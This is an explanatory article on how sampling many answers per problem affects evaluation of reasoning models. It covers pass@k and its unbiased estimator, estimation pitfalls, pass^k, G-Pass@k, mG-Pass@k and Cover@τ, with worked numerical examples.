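# Pass@k, G-Pass@k and related measures: how sampling several answers per problem changes what counts as success for reasoning models

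## Why one problem gets many answers, and what accuracy averages over

Pass@k, pass^k, G-Pass@k and Cover@τ measure how well a language model solves problems that have a checkable answer, mostly in mathematics and programming. They exist because a model that receives the same question a hundred times will usually write a hundred different responses, and some may reach the right answer while others do not. Saying that a model "solves" a problem can therefore mean that it succeeds on average, at least once in several tries, in most tries, or every time. Each measure uses one of these meanings, so a model can rank high on one measure and lower on another. The ambiguity matters most for reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought (the working before the final answer) and so have many chances to go a different way.

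### How a model draws an answer

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the longer text. In an example from *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), "eggs" and "butter" can be nearly tied as the next word after "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and". If the software picks each token at random according to the probabilities, it is sampling, and one complete answer produced this way is a sample (also called a response or an attempt).

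Real probabilities look much the same. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the five most likely next tokens at one point in a model's answer: "know" at 49.75%, "have" at 43.91%, "need" at 3.18%, "'m" at 2.47% and "'ve" at 0.49%. The preceding word was evidently "I". Sampling with these probabilities unchanged gives "know" about half the time and "have" nearly as often, and the answer may continue quite differently after each.

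Two settings reshape the list before the draw. Temperature works on the raw scores, or logits, from which the model computes its probabilities. If token x has logit u_x and the temperature is t, the formula that Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give is

$$P(x) = \frac{\exp(u_x/t)}{\sum_{x'} \exp(u_{x'}/t)}$$

At t = 1 the probabilities don't change. Below 1, likely tokens gain probability and unlikely ones lose it. At t = 0.5, "know" in the list above rises to 56%, "have" stays near 44%, and "need" drops from 3.2% to 0.2%.

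Top-p sampling removes the least likely tokens instead. Holtzman and colleagues proposed it as nucleus sampling because drawing from the full vocabulary gave them incoherent text. The vocabulary contains tens of thousands of very unlikely tokens, and their combined probability is high enough that one turns up now and then. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total, discards the others and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 100%. With the total at 95%, the set above shrinks to "know", "have" and "need", and "know" gets 51%. Yuan and colleagues used temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.95 together in their sampling tests.

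Greedy decoding removes the random draw by always taking the most likely token, which is what sampling approaches as the temperature falls to zero. In theory, the same question then gets the same answer every time.

In practice, greedy decoding often gives different answers to the same question. Yuan and colleagues took the "know" and "have" figures from one greedy run. In a second, "have" ranked first, by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers differed from there on. The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order in which a chip adds them slightly changes the sum, which can change the choice between two nearly tied tokens. Yuan and colleagues found such near-ties to be common in reasoning models. They ran four small open models on twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size (how many requests the hardware handles together). With a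 common 16-bit number format, the greedy accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on a 2024 competition set varied with a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, the standard deviation on the same problems was 1.71 points. In 32-bit arithmetic, the variation nearly disappeared for both.

An experiment in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows the same thing with a single prompt. The company asked a large Qwen3 model for 1,000 answers about the physicist Richard Feynman at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". Yuan and colleagues had blamed parallel threads that finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking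 Machines Lab instead blames changes in batch size. It found that the same batch of requests gives identical results each time, but batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which users can't know. When the company's engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical, but one test load took 42 seconds instead of 26.

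Even a perfectly repeatable greedy answer is a limited measure of ability, because it is only one of the many answers the model could give and people mostly use these models with sampling switched on. Some developers no longer let users turn sampling off. The AI company Anthropic sets temperature to 1.0 by default and has long warned that even 0.0 does not make results fully deterministic. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 reject any request that changes temperature or top-p from the default. A user's error message in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows a similar refusal, with 1 as the only temperature allowed. Anyone testing such a model has to decide how to count answers that vary.

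### What counts as a correct answer

Counting needs a rule for marking each answer right or wrong. On mathematics benchmarks a program called a verifier does this, usually by finding the final answer in the text and comparing it with the known one. Three problem sets come up constantly:

- GSM8K consists of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. It comes from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*.
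- MATH consists of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, sorted into five levels of difficulty.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students with whole-number answers. Hendrycks and colleagues put its problems at their hardest level, and one year's contest supplies only thirty of them.

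Matching a model's answer to the correct one is not trivial. In MATH the model has to put its final answer inside a box command, and the program reads what is in the box. Hendrycks and colleagues had to write rules so that 0.5 matches 1/2, stray spaces are ignored, and the factors of a polynomial can come in any order. Even so, a model may get the mathematics right and ignore the box. This happened often enough that *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of open models, uses a verifier with three ways of finding an answer instead of one. It reports that this change sometimes raised the same models' MATH scores by up to 10 points.

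A verifier of this kind checks only the final answer, so a solution with faulty reasoning passes if that answer is correct. In an older sense of the word, used by Cobbe and colleagues, verifiers are trained models that estimate how likely each of 100 solutions is to be correct and pick the highest-rated one. In most work on reasoning models, verifiers are rule-based programs such as Math-Verify.

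Every later measure builds on the per-problem success rate p, the probability that the verifier marks one sampled answer to a given problem correct. (The p in "top-p" is a different quantity.) This rate depends on the temperature, the prompt and the way the verifier reads answers, as well as on the model. Evaluators can't observe p directly, so they estimate it as c/n, where c is the number of correct answers among n samples. Five correct answers out of eight give an estimate of 0.625.

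### The table behind the score

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) represents an evaluation as a table with one row for each problem and one column for each trial, where 1 means a correct sample and 0 an incorrect one. Here is an invented example with four problems and eight samples of each.

| Problem | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
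| W | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| X | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.5% |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Each column is one complete run of the benchmark. An evaluator who ran it only once would have reported 25%, 50% or 75%, depending on which column came up. The average over all 32 cells is 15/32, or about 47%, and this is the estimate of pass@1, also called per-sample accuracy. Averaging the four row shares gives the same number. With T problems and success rates p₁ to p_T, the quantity being estimated is

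$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} p_i$$

Pass@1 is the chance that a randomly chosen problem, asked once, gets a correct answer. Yuan and colleagues treat it as another name for mean accuracy over repeated runs. A single greedy run estimates something else. It scores each problem once, as 0 or 1, and a problem with a success rate of 0.4 can get either score. Cobbe and colleagues scored their baseline, a model without a trained verifier, from one temperature-0 answer per problem, and *Tulu 3* used greedy answers for GSM8K and MATH, so accuracy figures from different papers do not always measure the same thing.

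A popular training method also pushes up something very close to pass@1. A base model is a language model that has finished pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text, and has had no further training. Papers use the term loosely. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as its "base" model, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions.

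Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* introduced, starts from an existing model, samples answers to training problems and runs a verifier on each one. A correct answer earns a fixed reward, a wrong one earns nothing, and training makes the rewarded kinds of answer more likely. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) defines the training objective as the expected reward of one sampled answer to a randomly drawn training problem. With a reward of 1 or 0, that is pass@1 on the training set. (In *Tulu 3* the reward is 10, and a penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started.) A method that raises this average can still lower the success rate on some problems, which contributes to the dispute over whether RLVR narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

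### Two models with the same average

Dragoi and colleagues use two imaginary models to show what the average leaves out. Model A has a success rate of 0.5 on every problem, while Model B has a success rate of 1 on half the problems and 0 on the other half. Both have a pass@1 of 50%.

Every row of A's table would mix ones and zeros, like a string of coin tosses, while each row of B's would be all ones or all zeros, so drawing more samples would add nothing new. Repeated runs would hint at this difference, because on thirty problems A's score would typically stray about nine points from 50%, while B's would be 50% every time. But evaluators usually average that variation away as noise, which leaves the same score for both. A is the better choice for someone who can check answers and try several times, and B for someone who needs to know in advance which problems the model will get right.

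To tell the two apart, an evaluator has to look at each row before averaging. The natural questions are how often the model is correct on that problem, and whether it is ever, mostly or always correct. In the invented table of four problems, the same 32 marks give four defensible scores: the model is correct in 47% of all samples, at least once on three problems (75%), more than half the time on two (50%), and every time on one (25%). A and B tie on the first question, but A does better on "ever" and B on "always".

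## Pass@k: the chance that at least one of k answers is correct

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples for a problem is correct. If the model's success rate on the problem is p, one sample fails with probability 1 − p. The samples are independent draws, so all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one is correct, which gives

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

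For a benchmark of T problems, pass@k is the average of the per-problem values:

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

At k = 1, pass@k is the per-sample accuracy of the previous section, but at larger k it can be very different. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) includes three Python exercises on which Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on public code, had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Averaged over the three exercises, pass@1 is 36%. With ten samples each, success is practically certain on the first exercise, 84% likely on the second and 5% likely on the third, so pass@10 is 63%. With 100 samples, the second is practically certain too, the third reaches 39%, and pass@100 is 80%. After the first two or three samples, almost all of the gain comes from the exercises the model usually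 gets wrong.

### From program search to mathematics

Pass@k comes from program synthesis, the automatic generation of code. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) built a system that turned line-by-line English descriptions of short C++ programs into working code. For each line, a translation model proposed up to 100 versions. A search then tried combinations of them, most probable first, until one compiled and passed a set of public tests or the search reached its limit of B trials. Their score, the "success rate at B", was the share of programs the system got right within B trials. The system got 25.6% of programs right using only the top translation of every line, and 44.7% when the search was allowed 100 trials.

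This differed slightly from pass@k. The search tried its candidates in order without repeating any, so its attempts were not independent draws and the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k does not apply. The system also had to submit a single program at the end, and whether that program counted as correct depended partly on hidden tests that the search had not used.

Chen and colleagues credited the measure to Kulal's team, called it pass@k and applied it to independent samples from a language model. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. A unit test runs the code on a chosen input and checks the output. The 12-billion-parameter Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

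Pass@k suited code well. Researchers had mostly scored generated code by its textual similarity to a reference solution, but a correct program can take many forms, and Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often scored higher on similarity than right ones. Tests avoid this problem, and programmers already rely on them. A programmer also tends to write something, run it, and try again if it fails, and Chen and colleagues treat drawing many samples and keeping one that passes as a rough stand-in for this process. A user who has tests can run them to find a sample that passes, and so get the benefit that pass@k measures.

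Papers soon began to report pass@1, pass@10 and pass@100 routinely. *CodeGen* (Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues, 2022) reported all three for a family of open code models and for competing models. A 2.7-billion-parameter model from this family scored higher than a 2.5-billion-parameter Codex at k = 1 (23.7% against 21.4%) but lower at k = 100 (57.0% against 59.5%).

In such tables, pass@1 and pass@100 scores printed side by side may describe the same model at two different temperatures. Chen and colleagues found that one small Codex model did best at temperature 0.2 for pass@1 and at 0.8 for pass@100, since a higher temperature gives more varied attempts and only one has to be correct. Following them, Nijkamp and colleagues tested three temperatures and reported the best result separately for each k.

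Within months, Cobbe and colleagues, also at OpenAI, applied the same idea to mathematics. They scored models on GSM8K by "test@N", the share of problems solved at least once in N guesses, and used it to decide when to stop training. Over 100 passes through the training data, test@1 improved more or less steadily, while test@100 peaked within the first few passes and then fell sharply. They attributed the fall to overconfidence, which left the model exploring too few kinds of solution. Their trained verifier needed varied solutions to choose from, so they generated these with a model trained for only two passes. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues extended pass@k to every kind of task with an automatic verifier, and much of the debate over RLVR now relies on it.

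### Estimating it from n samples

Evaluators estimate pass@k, like p itself, from samples. The obvious method is to draw k samples per problem and see whether any is correct. It is right on average but noisy, because it squeezes k samples into one yes or no. Chen and colleagues instead drew more samples than they needed (n = 200 for values of k up to 100), counted the c correct ones, and computed

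$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where the symbol in the denominator stands for the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Nearly everyone now uses this estimator. It is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the whole experiment its average equals the true pass@k. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, a method for training models on pass@k directly, give a proof that needs almost no algebra:

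1. Pick any k of the n samples without looking at the results. They are k independent draws from the model, so the chance that at least one is correct is exactly 1 − (1 − p)^k. Score the group 1 if it contains a correct sample and 0 if it doesn't, and the score is right on average.
2. The same holds for every possible group of k. An average of scores that are each right on average is also right on average, even though the groups share samples.
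3. Nobody has to list the groups. A group scores 0 only if all its members come from the n − c incorrect samples, and the numerator of the fraction counts exactly those groups. Subtracting the fraction from 1 leaves the share of groups that score 1.

Chen and colleagues reach the same result by algebra. They take the fraction's value at every possible c, weight it by the probability of that c, and add everything up. The sum simplifies because

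$$\binom{n}{c}\binom{n-c}{k} = \binom{n}{k}\binom{n-k}{c}$$

Both sides count the ways to choose c of the n samples and then k of the others. After this substitution, (1 − p)^k is a common factor. The remaining terms are the probabilities of each possible number of correct answers in n − k draws, so they sum to 1. The expected value of the fraction is therefore (1 − p)^k, the true probability that k samples all fail.

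Suppose 2 of 10 samples are correct and k = 5. There are 252 ways to choose five samples from ten, and 56 of them include only incorrect ones, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 77.8%. A group misses both correct samples only if both are among the five left out, which has probability 5/10 × 4/9 = 2/9 and gives the same estimate. Multiplying fractions also avoids very large numbers, such as the 59-digit count of groups for n = 200 and k = 100. Chen and colleagues supply a script that uses this method.

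These calculations depend on the n samples being separate attempts at the same problem. *Beyond Pass@k: Measuring Reliability and Security of Agentic Code Generation* (2026) warns against setting n to the number of test cases run on a single program. A program that passes eight of ten tests is one failed attempt, but entering c = 8 and n = 10 would count it as a near-certain success.

### Two opposite errors

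A shortcut is to substitute the estimate c/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k. In the example this gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67.2%, about ten points below the unbiased estimate.

That one case does not show which number is better. If p really is 0.2, then 67.2% is exactly right and 77.8% is too high. The trouble appears over all the counts that could have come up. With p = 0.2 and ten samples, they are:

| Correct out of 10 | Chance of this count | Unbiased estimate of pass@5 | Putting c/10 into the formula |
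|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 26.8% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| 2 | 30.2% | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 91.7% | 83.2% |
| 4 | 8.8% | 97.6% | 92.2% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 96.9% |
| 6 or more | 0.6% | 100% | 99–100% |
| **Average, weighted by chance** | | **67.2%** | **59.4%** |

On average, the unbiased estimator equals the true pass@k, while the shortcut falls about eight points below it. Because the curve climbs steeply at small p and then flattens, getting one correct sample instead of the expected two lowers the shortcut's estimate by 26 points, but getting three raises it by only 16. Chen and colleagues describe the same flaw as drawing k samples from the pool of n with replacement, which can count one wrong answer as two failures.

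The shortcut's error shrinks slowly as n grows. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, it had not fully disappeared even when n was more than five times k, and simulations in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) confirm the bias. A team using the shortcut can therefore raise a model's score just by drawing more samples. *QuestA* (2025), which describes a training method for reasoning, gives both formulas and rejects the shortcut for having too much variance. That reason is mistaken, because the unbiased estimator corrects the bias and, according to Chen and colleagues, may even have slightly higher variance when n is small.

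The second error goes the other way and overestimates pass@k. Someone who sees only a benchmark's average accuracy may put that average into the formula. Take Model B's success rates from the previous section, with p = 1 on one problem and p = 0 on another. The average is 0.5, so for k = 5 the formula gives 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%. The true pass@5 is 50%, because the model always solves the first problem and never solves the second. Model A, with p = 0.5 on every problem, does have a pass@5 of 96.9%.

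The error also occurs with less extreme benchmarks. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) imagine an AI agent that succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of its tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, for an average of 35%. Putting 35% into the formula gives a pass@5 of 88%, but calculating pass@5 for each kind of task and then averaging over all tasks gives 75%.

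Both errors occur because the pass@k curve is concave in p, so the average of its values is never higher than its value at the average p. In the first error, the spread in p comes from chance and should cancel out, but with the shortcut it lowers the estimate. In the second, the spread is a real difference between problems, and using the average p ignores it, which makes the result too high.

The second error also removes the reason for computing pass@k, because a higher average always produces a higher result, so models would keep their pass@1 order at every k. The actual order can change as k grows. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) compares two sets of three success rates: 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, with a pass@1 of 53%, and 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25, with a pass@1 of 13%. At k = 20, the second set reaches 84%, while the first reaches only 67% because the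 problem with a 0.001 success rate is still very unlikely to be solved.

### When k gets close to n

When k equals n, the only group is the whole set of samples. The estimate for each problem is then 1 if any sample was correct and 0 otherwise, so the benchmark score is the share of problems solved at least once. In the invented table of four problems with eight samples each, that share is 75%. The estimated pass@4 for the same table is 62.5%, because the problem with one correct sample scores one half instead of 1.

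The estimate is still unbiased at k = n, but it no longer benefits from extra samples. As k approaches n, there are fewer groups to average over: ten samples contain 252 groups of five, ten groups of nine and one group of ten. If only one of the n samples is correct, for example, the estimate is k/n. With ten samples, that one success raises the estimate from zero to 20% at k = 2 and to 90% at k = 9.

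Walder and Karkhanis give a formula for the noise when n is much larger than k. The variance of the estimate for one problem is approximately

$$\frac{k^2\,p\,(1-p)^{2k-1}}{n}$$

This is largest at p = 1/(2k), where it is about k/(5.4n). So the worst-case noise depends on the ratio of k to n, and it comes from problems the model solves about once in 2k tries. Problems it solves often or never add almost none.

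*Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a study of language models that fill in a text out of order, calculates worst-case 95% margins of error for pass@k on mathematics benchmarks. With n = 128 samples per problem and k = 32, the margin is ±1.9 points on 500 problems from MATH and ±7.9 points on the 30 problems of one year's AIME. The paper recommends drawing two to four times as many samples as the largest k. Applying the same calculation to k = n gives about ±4.4 and ±18 points. Real margins are smaller, because few benchmarks consist entirely of problems at the noisiest success rate. The margins also cover only the randomness in sampling answers to these particular problems. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, extra attempts don't reduce the uncertainty about problems that the benchmark left out.

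Published curves often run to k = n. Yue and colleagues set n to the largest k they plot, 128 for MATH and GSM8K and 1,024 for the 2024 AIME, so the last point on each curve is the share of problems solved at least once. On a 30-problem contest, one problem changes that value by 3.3 points. A model will almost certainly solve a problem with a 1% success rate at least once in 1,024 tries, so the uncertainty in that value comes only from problems the model solves around once in a thousand tries.

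The same noise can interfere with training. Walder and Karkhanis drew 16 samples per problem and trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model either for pass@8 or, with an earlier method, for pass@16. The model trained for pass@8 did better on MATH even when tested at k = 16, scoring 48.4% against 44.8%. They presume the cause was the noisier training signal when k equals the number of samples.

The estimator doesn't work when k is larger than n, since ten samples, for example, contain no group of eleven. Walder and Karkhanis use a theorem of Kolmogorov to show that no unbiased estimator of pass@k exists in this case. With one sample, any scoring rule gives one value for a correct answer and another for an incorrect one, so its average over many repetitions is a linear function of p. It therefore can't match pass@2, which is 2p − p², for every p. In general, the average of a scoring rule based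 on n samples can only match polynomials in p up to degree n, and pass@k has degree k. Estimating pass@k for k larger than n requires an assumption about how success rates vary across problems. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) uses this approach to predict pass@k on MATH for up to ten attempts.

### What a high pass@k promises

Pass@k measures the chance that a correct answer is among the k samples, not whether anyone can find it. Chen and colleagues interpret it as the score of an oracle that already knows the tests and picks the best of k samples. They also measured performance without the oracle, using a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions. One sample per problem solved 37.7% of HumanEval. With 100 samples per problem, choosing one that passed the tests solved 77.5%, while choosing the one with the highest average log-probability per token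 solved 44.5%. Someone using code completion in an editor usually has no tests to run, so their situation is much closer to choosing without the oracle.

The gap is harder to close in mathematics. On the benchmark from *HARP* (2024), pass@k rose from 57.3% at k = 1 to 85.7% at k = 64, but submitting the most common of the 64 answers reached only 66.3%. Majority voting therefore captured 9 of the 28 points. The verifier on such a benchmark needs the known answer, which a user with a new problem doesn't have. Unit tests are different, because a programmer can often write them before any solution exists. Formal mathematics resembles code in this respect, because a proof-checking program can accept or reject each attempt on a problem that nobody has solved, so a high pass@k is useful there.

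Milletarì and Kundu note that an agent that eventually succeeds after retries may still be a poor choice for long tasks, where each attempt uses a lot of time and computing power.

Yue and colleagues use pass@k to find the limits of what a model can solve, not to test its practical usefulness. For that purpose the lack of a verifier doesn't matter, but lucky guesses at the final answer can still inflate the result. They also note that at an astronomically large k even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, so a limit found this way always depends on the number of attempts.

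## Pass^k, G-Pass@k and Cover@τ: asking for repeated success

Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k samples for a problem are correct, averaged over problems. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *τ-bench* for agents, which are language models that act through software tools. In their benchmark, an agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline, answering questions and looking up or changing records in the company's database. A second language model plays the customer. An attempt succeeds if the database ends up in the one correct state and the agent has given the customer all the information the task requires.

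Pass@k is a poor fit for customer-service agents, because a failed attempt, such as cancelling the wrong flight, can't be discarded the way a programmer discards failed code. Yao and colleagues point out that a real agent gets one chance to serve each user and has to follow the rules across millions of conversations. Different people will also word the same request differently. In τ-bench, the task and the database stay the same across attempts, and only the wording of the conversation varies. The agent ran at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1, so much of the variation probably came from the customer.

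If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k succeed with probability p^k. For T problems,

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} p_i^{\,k}$$

A problem with a 90% success rate therefore has a pass^8 of 43%. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which tests agents under production-like stress, cautions that real attempts often aren't independent. For example, one server outage can make several attempts fail together, and p^k is then no longer exact.

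### Estimating pass^k

With c correct samples out of n, the estimate for one problem is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The pass^k estimator is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain only correct answers. It is unbiased for the same reason as the pass@k estimator.

Pass^k is the chance of k successes in a row, and pass@k is one minus the chance of k failures in a row. The two errors that affect pass@k therefore also affect pass^k, but in the opposite direction. With successes and failures swapped, the earlier table for a success rate of 0.2 also describes an agent that succeeds 80% of the time. That agent's true pass^5 is 32.8%, but putting c/10 into p⁵ overestimates it at 40.6% on average. Putting a benchmark's average accuracy into the formula instead gives a result that is too low. The best agent that Yao and colleagues tested succeeded in about 61% of attempts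 at the shop tasks, and 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2%, but its measured pass^8 was just under 25%.

The estimate is also very noisy when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents, takes an agent with eight successes in ten trials, computes a pass^8 of 2.2%, and presents this as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience. The arithmetic is right, because only one of the 45 possible groups of eight trials contains no failure. But an agent with a true success rate of 80% would satisfy eight users in a row 16.8% of the time. For such an agent, the estimator averages 16.8% over many experiments, but a single experiment gives 100% after ten successes, 20% after nine, 2.2% after eight and zero after fewer.

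Agent evaluations often set k equal to n. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, and *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, both compute pass@3 and pass^3 from three attempts per task. Pass^3 is then the share of tasks the agent solved all three times. An agent with an 80% chance of solving a task on each attempt will succeed three times in a row about half the time, so three successes are weak evidence that it solves the task reliably. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) says that too few papers report how many runs a score is based on.

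Milletarì and Kundu derive exact formulas for the sampling noise of the pass@k and pass^k estimators. When n is much larger than k, the noise in pass^k is greatest at a success rate of 1 − 1/(2k), compared with 1/(2k) for pass@k. At k = 16, the noise in pass^k is therefore greatest on problems the model solves about 97% of the time.

### G-Pass@k: a threshold between one and all

Requiring success every time is strict, since one failure in sixteen attempts counts the same as sixteen failures. In *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) added a tolerance threshold τ to the pass^k formula, borrowing the idea from a scoring method for object detection in images. (The τ in τ-bench is unrelated and stands for "tool-agent-user".) G-Pass@k at threshold τ is the probability that at least ⌈τk⌉ (τk rounded up to a whole number) of k samples are correct. With k =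 16, τ = 0.5 requires eight correct samples, τ = 0.75 requires twelve and τ = 1 requires all sixteen.

If p were known, the value for one problem would be

$$\sum_{j=\lceil \tau k\rceil}^{k}\binom{k}{j}\,p^{\,j}(1-p)^{k-j}$$

Each term is the probability of exactly j correct samples, and the sum adds up every j that meets the threshold. Since p is unknown, Liu and colleagues estimate the value from c correct samples out of n:

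$$\sum_{j=\lceil \tau k\rceil}^{c}\frac{\binom{c}{j}\binom{n-c}{k-j}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The parts of this formula count groups of k samples:

- $\binom{c}{j}$ is the number of ways to pick j samples from the c correct ones.
- $\binom{n-c}{k-j}$ is the number of ways to fill the other k − j places with incorrect samples.
- Their product is the number of groups with exactly j correct samples, and dividing by $\binom{n}{k}$ turns it into a share of all groups.
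- The sum starts at the smallest j that meets the threshold. It can stop at c because no group contains more than c correct samples. If c is below the threshold, the estimate is zero.

These shares follow the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement. Liu and colleagues present the resulting estimate as an approximation that gets closer to the exact formula as n grows, and they checked it by simulating a model with a success rate of 0.4. The previous section's argument about groups of k samples proves that the estimate is in fact right on average for any n of at least k, and that extra samples only reduce its noise.

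Pass@k and pass^k are both special cases of G-Pass@k. For any positive τ up to 1/k, τk rounds up to 1, so one correct sample is enough. The sum then equals 1 minus the share of groups with no correct samples, which is the pass@k estimator. Liu and colleagues state this as a limit as τ approaches 0, but *Sequent-Prover* (2026), a paper on training agents for formal reasoning, notes that τ = 1/k is already low enough. τ can't be exactly 0, because every group would then pass, even one with no correct samples. When τ = 1, only the term with j = k remains. Its second factor is 1, so the estimate is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, which is pass^k.

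To get a single score, Liu and colleagues average G-Pass@k over all thresholds from one half to 1 and call the result mG-Pass@k:

$$\text{mG-Pass@}k = 2\int_{0.5}^{1}\text{G-Pass@}k_{\tau}\,d\tau = \frac{2}{k}\sum_{i=\lceil 0.5k\rceil+1}^{k}\text{G-Pass@}k_{i/k}$$

The factor of 2 is there because the thresholds span only half a unit. G-Pass@k changes only when the required number of correct samples changes, so its graph is a staircase with steps 1/k wide, and the integral becomes a sum.

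When k is even, mG-Pass@k gives partial credit. A group of four samples scores 1 if all four are correct, 1/2 if three are, and 0 otherwise. A group of sixteen scores 0 for eight or fewer correct samples and gains 1/8 for each additional one.

When k is odd, the published sum does not equal the integral. For k = 5 it includes only the terms for at least four correct answers and for all five, each with weight 2/5, so a model that is always correct scores 0.8. It omits the thresholds between 0.5 and 0.6, which require at least three correct answers. In general, the highest possible score for odd k is 1 − 1/k, or 67% at k = 3. Adding G-Pass@k for a bare majority, with weight 1/k, corrects the sum. Liu and colleagues used k = 4, 8 and 16, so the error does not affect their results.

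### One problem under every measure

Suppose a model gets 8 of 10 samples right on one problem, and k = 4. There are 210 ways to choose four samples from ten. All four are correct in 70 of these groups, three in 112 and two in 28. Every group has at least two correct samples, because only two of the ten are incorrect.

| Measure | Groups that count | Estimate from 8 out of 10 | Value if p is exactly 0.8 |
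|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | – | 80% | 80% |
| Pass@4 | at least 1 correct: 210 | 100% | 99.8% |
| G-Pass@4, τ = 0.5 | at least 2 correct: 210 | 100% | 97.3% |
| G-Pass@4, τ = 0.75 | at least 3 correct: 182 | 86.7% | 81.9% |
| G-Pass@4, τ = 1 (pass^4) | all 4 correct: 70 | 33.3% | 41.0% |
| mG-Pass@4 | average of the two rows above | 60% | 61.4% |

The same ten samples give scores from 33% to 100%. The last two columns differ because a success rate of 0.8 can produce results other than eight correct samples out of ten.

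### Cover@τ: a threshold on the success rate itself

Dragoi and colleagues arrived at a similar measure independently in 2025, while looking for a better way to tell which problems a model can solve. Cover@τ is the share of problems whose success rate is at least τ:

$$\text{Cover@}\tau = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\{p_i \ge \tau\}$$

The symbol **1** stands for 1 if the condition in braces is true and 0 if it is false. In the invented table of problems W, X, Y and Z, with success rates of 100%, 75%, 12.5% and 0%, Cover@0.1 is 75%, Cover@0.5 is 50% and Cover@0.8 is 25%. (Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with most of the weight on low ones when k is large.)

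Cover@τ looks almost the same as G-Pass@k, but it applies the threshold to a problem's success rate p, while G-Pass@k applies it to the result of k random draws. Each problem therefore either counts or doesn't under Cover@τ, with no k to choose, whereas G-Pass@k can give it any score between 0 and 1. For example, if τ is 0.75 and two problems have success rates of 0.7 and 0.8, Cover@τ counts only the second. G-Pass@4 gives them 65% and 82%, because four draws are too few to distinguish such similar rates reliably.

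Cover@τ doesn't use k, which makes it simpler to define but harder to estimate. Dragoi and colleagues use c/n in place of p. If the true rate is 0.75, the threshold 0.8 and n = 16, the problem should not count, but it will still get the 13 or more correct samples it needs about 40% of the time. With 160 samples, this happens less than a tenth of the time. No scoring rule based on n samples can remove the bias completely, because the average of any such rule is a polynomial in p, as the previous section explained, and a polynomial can't jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold. G-Pass@k has no such jump, so it has an unbiased estimator.

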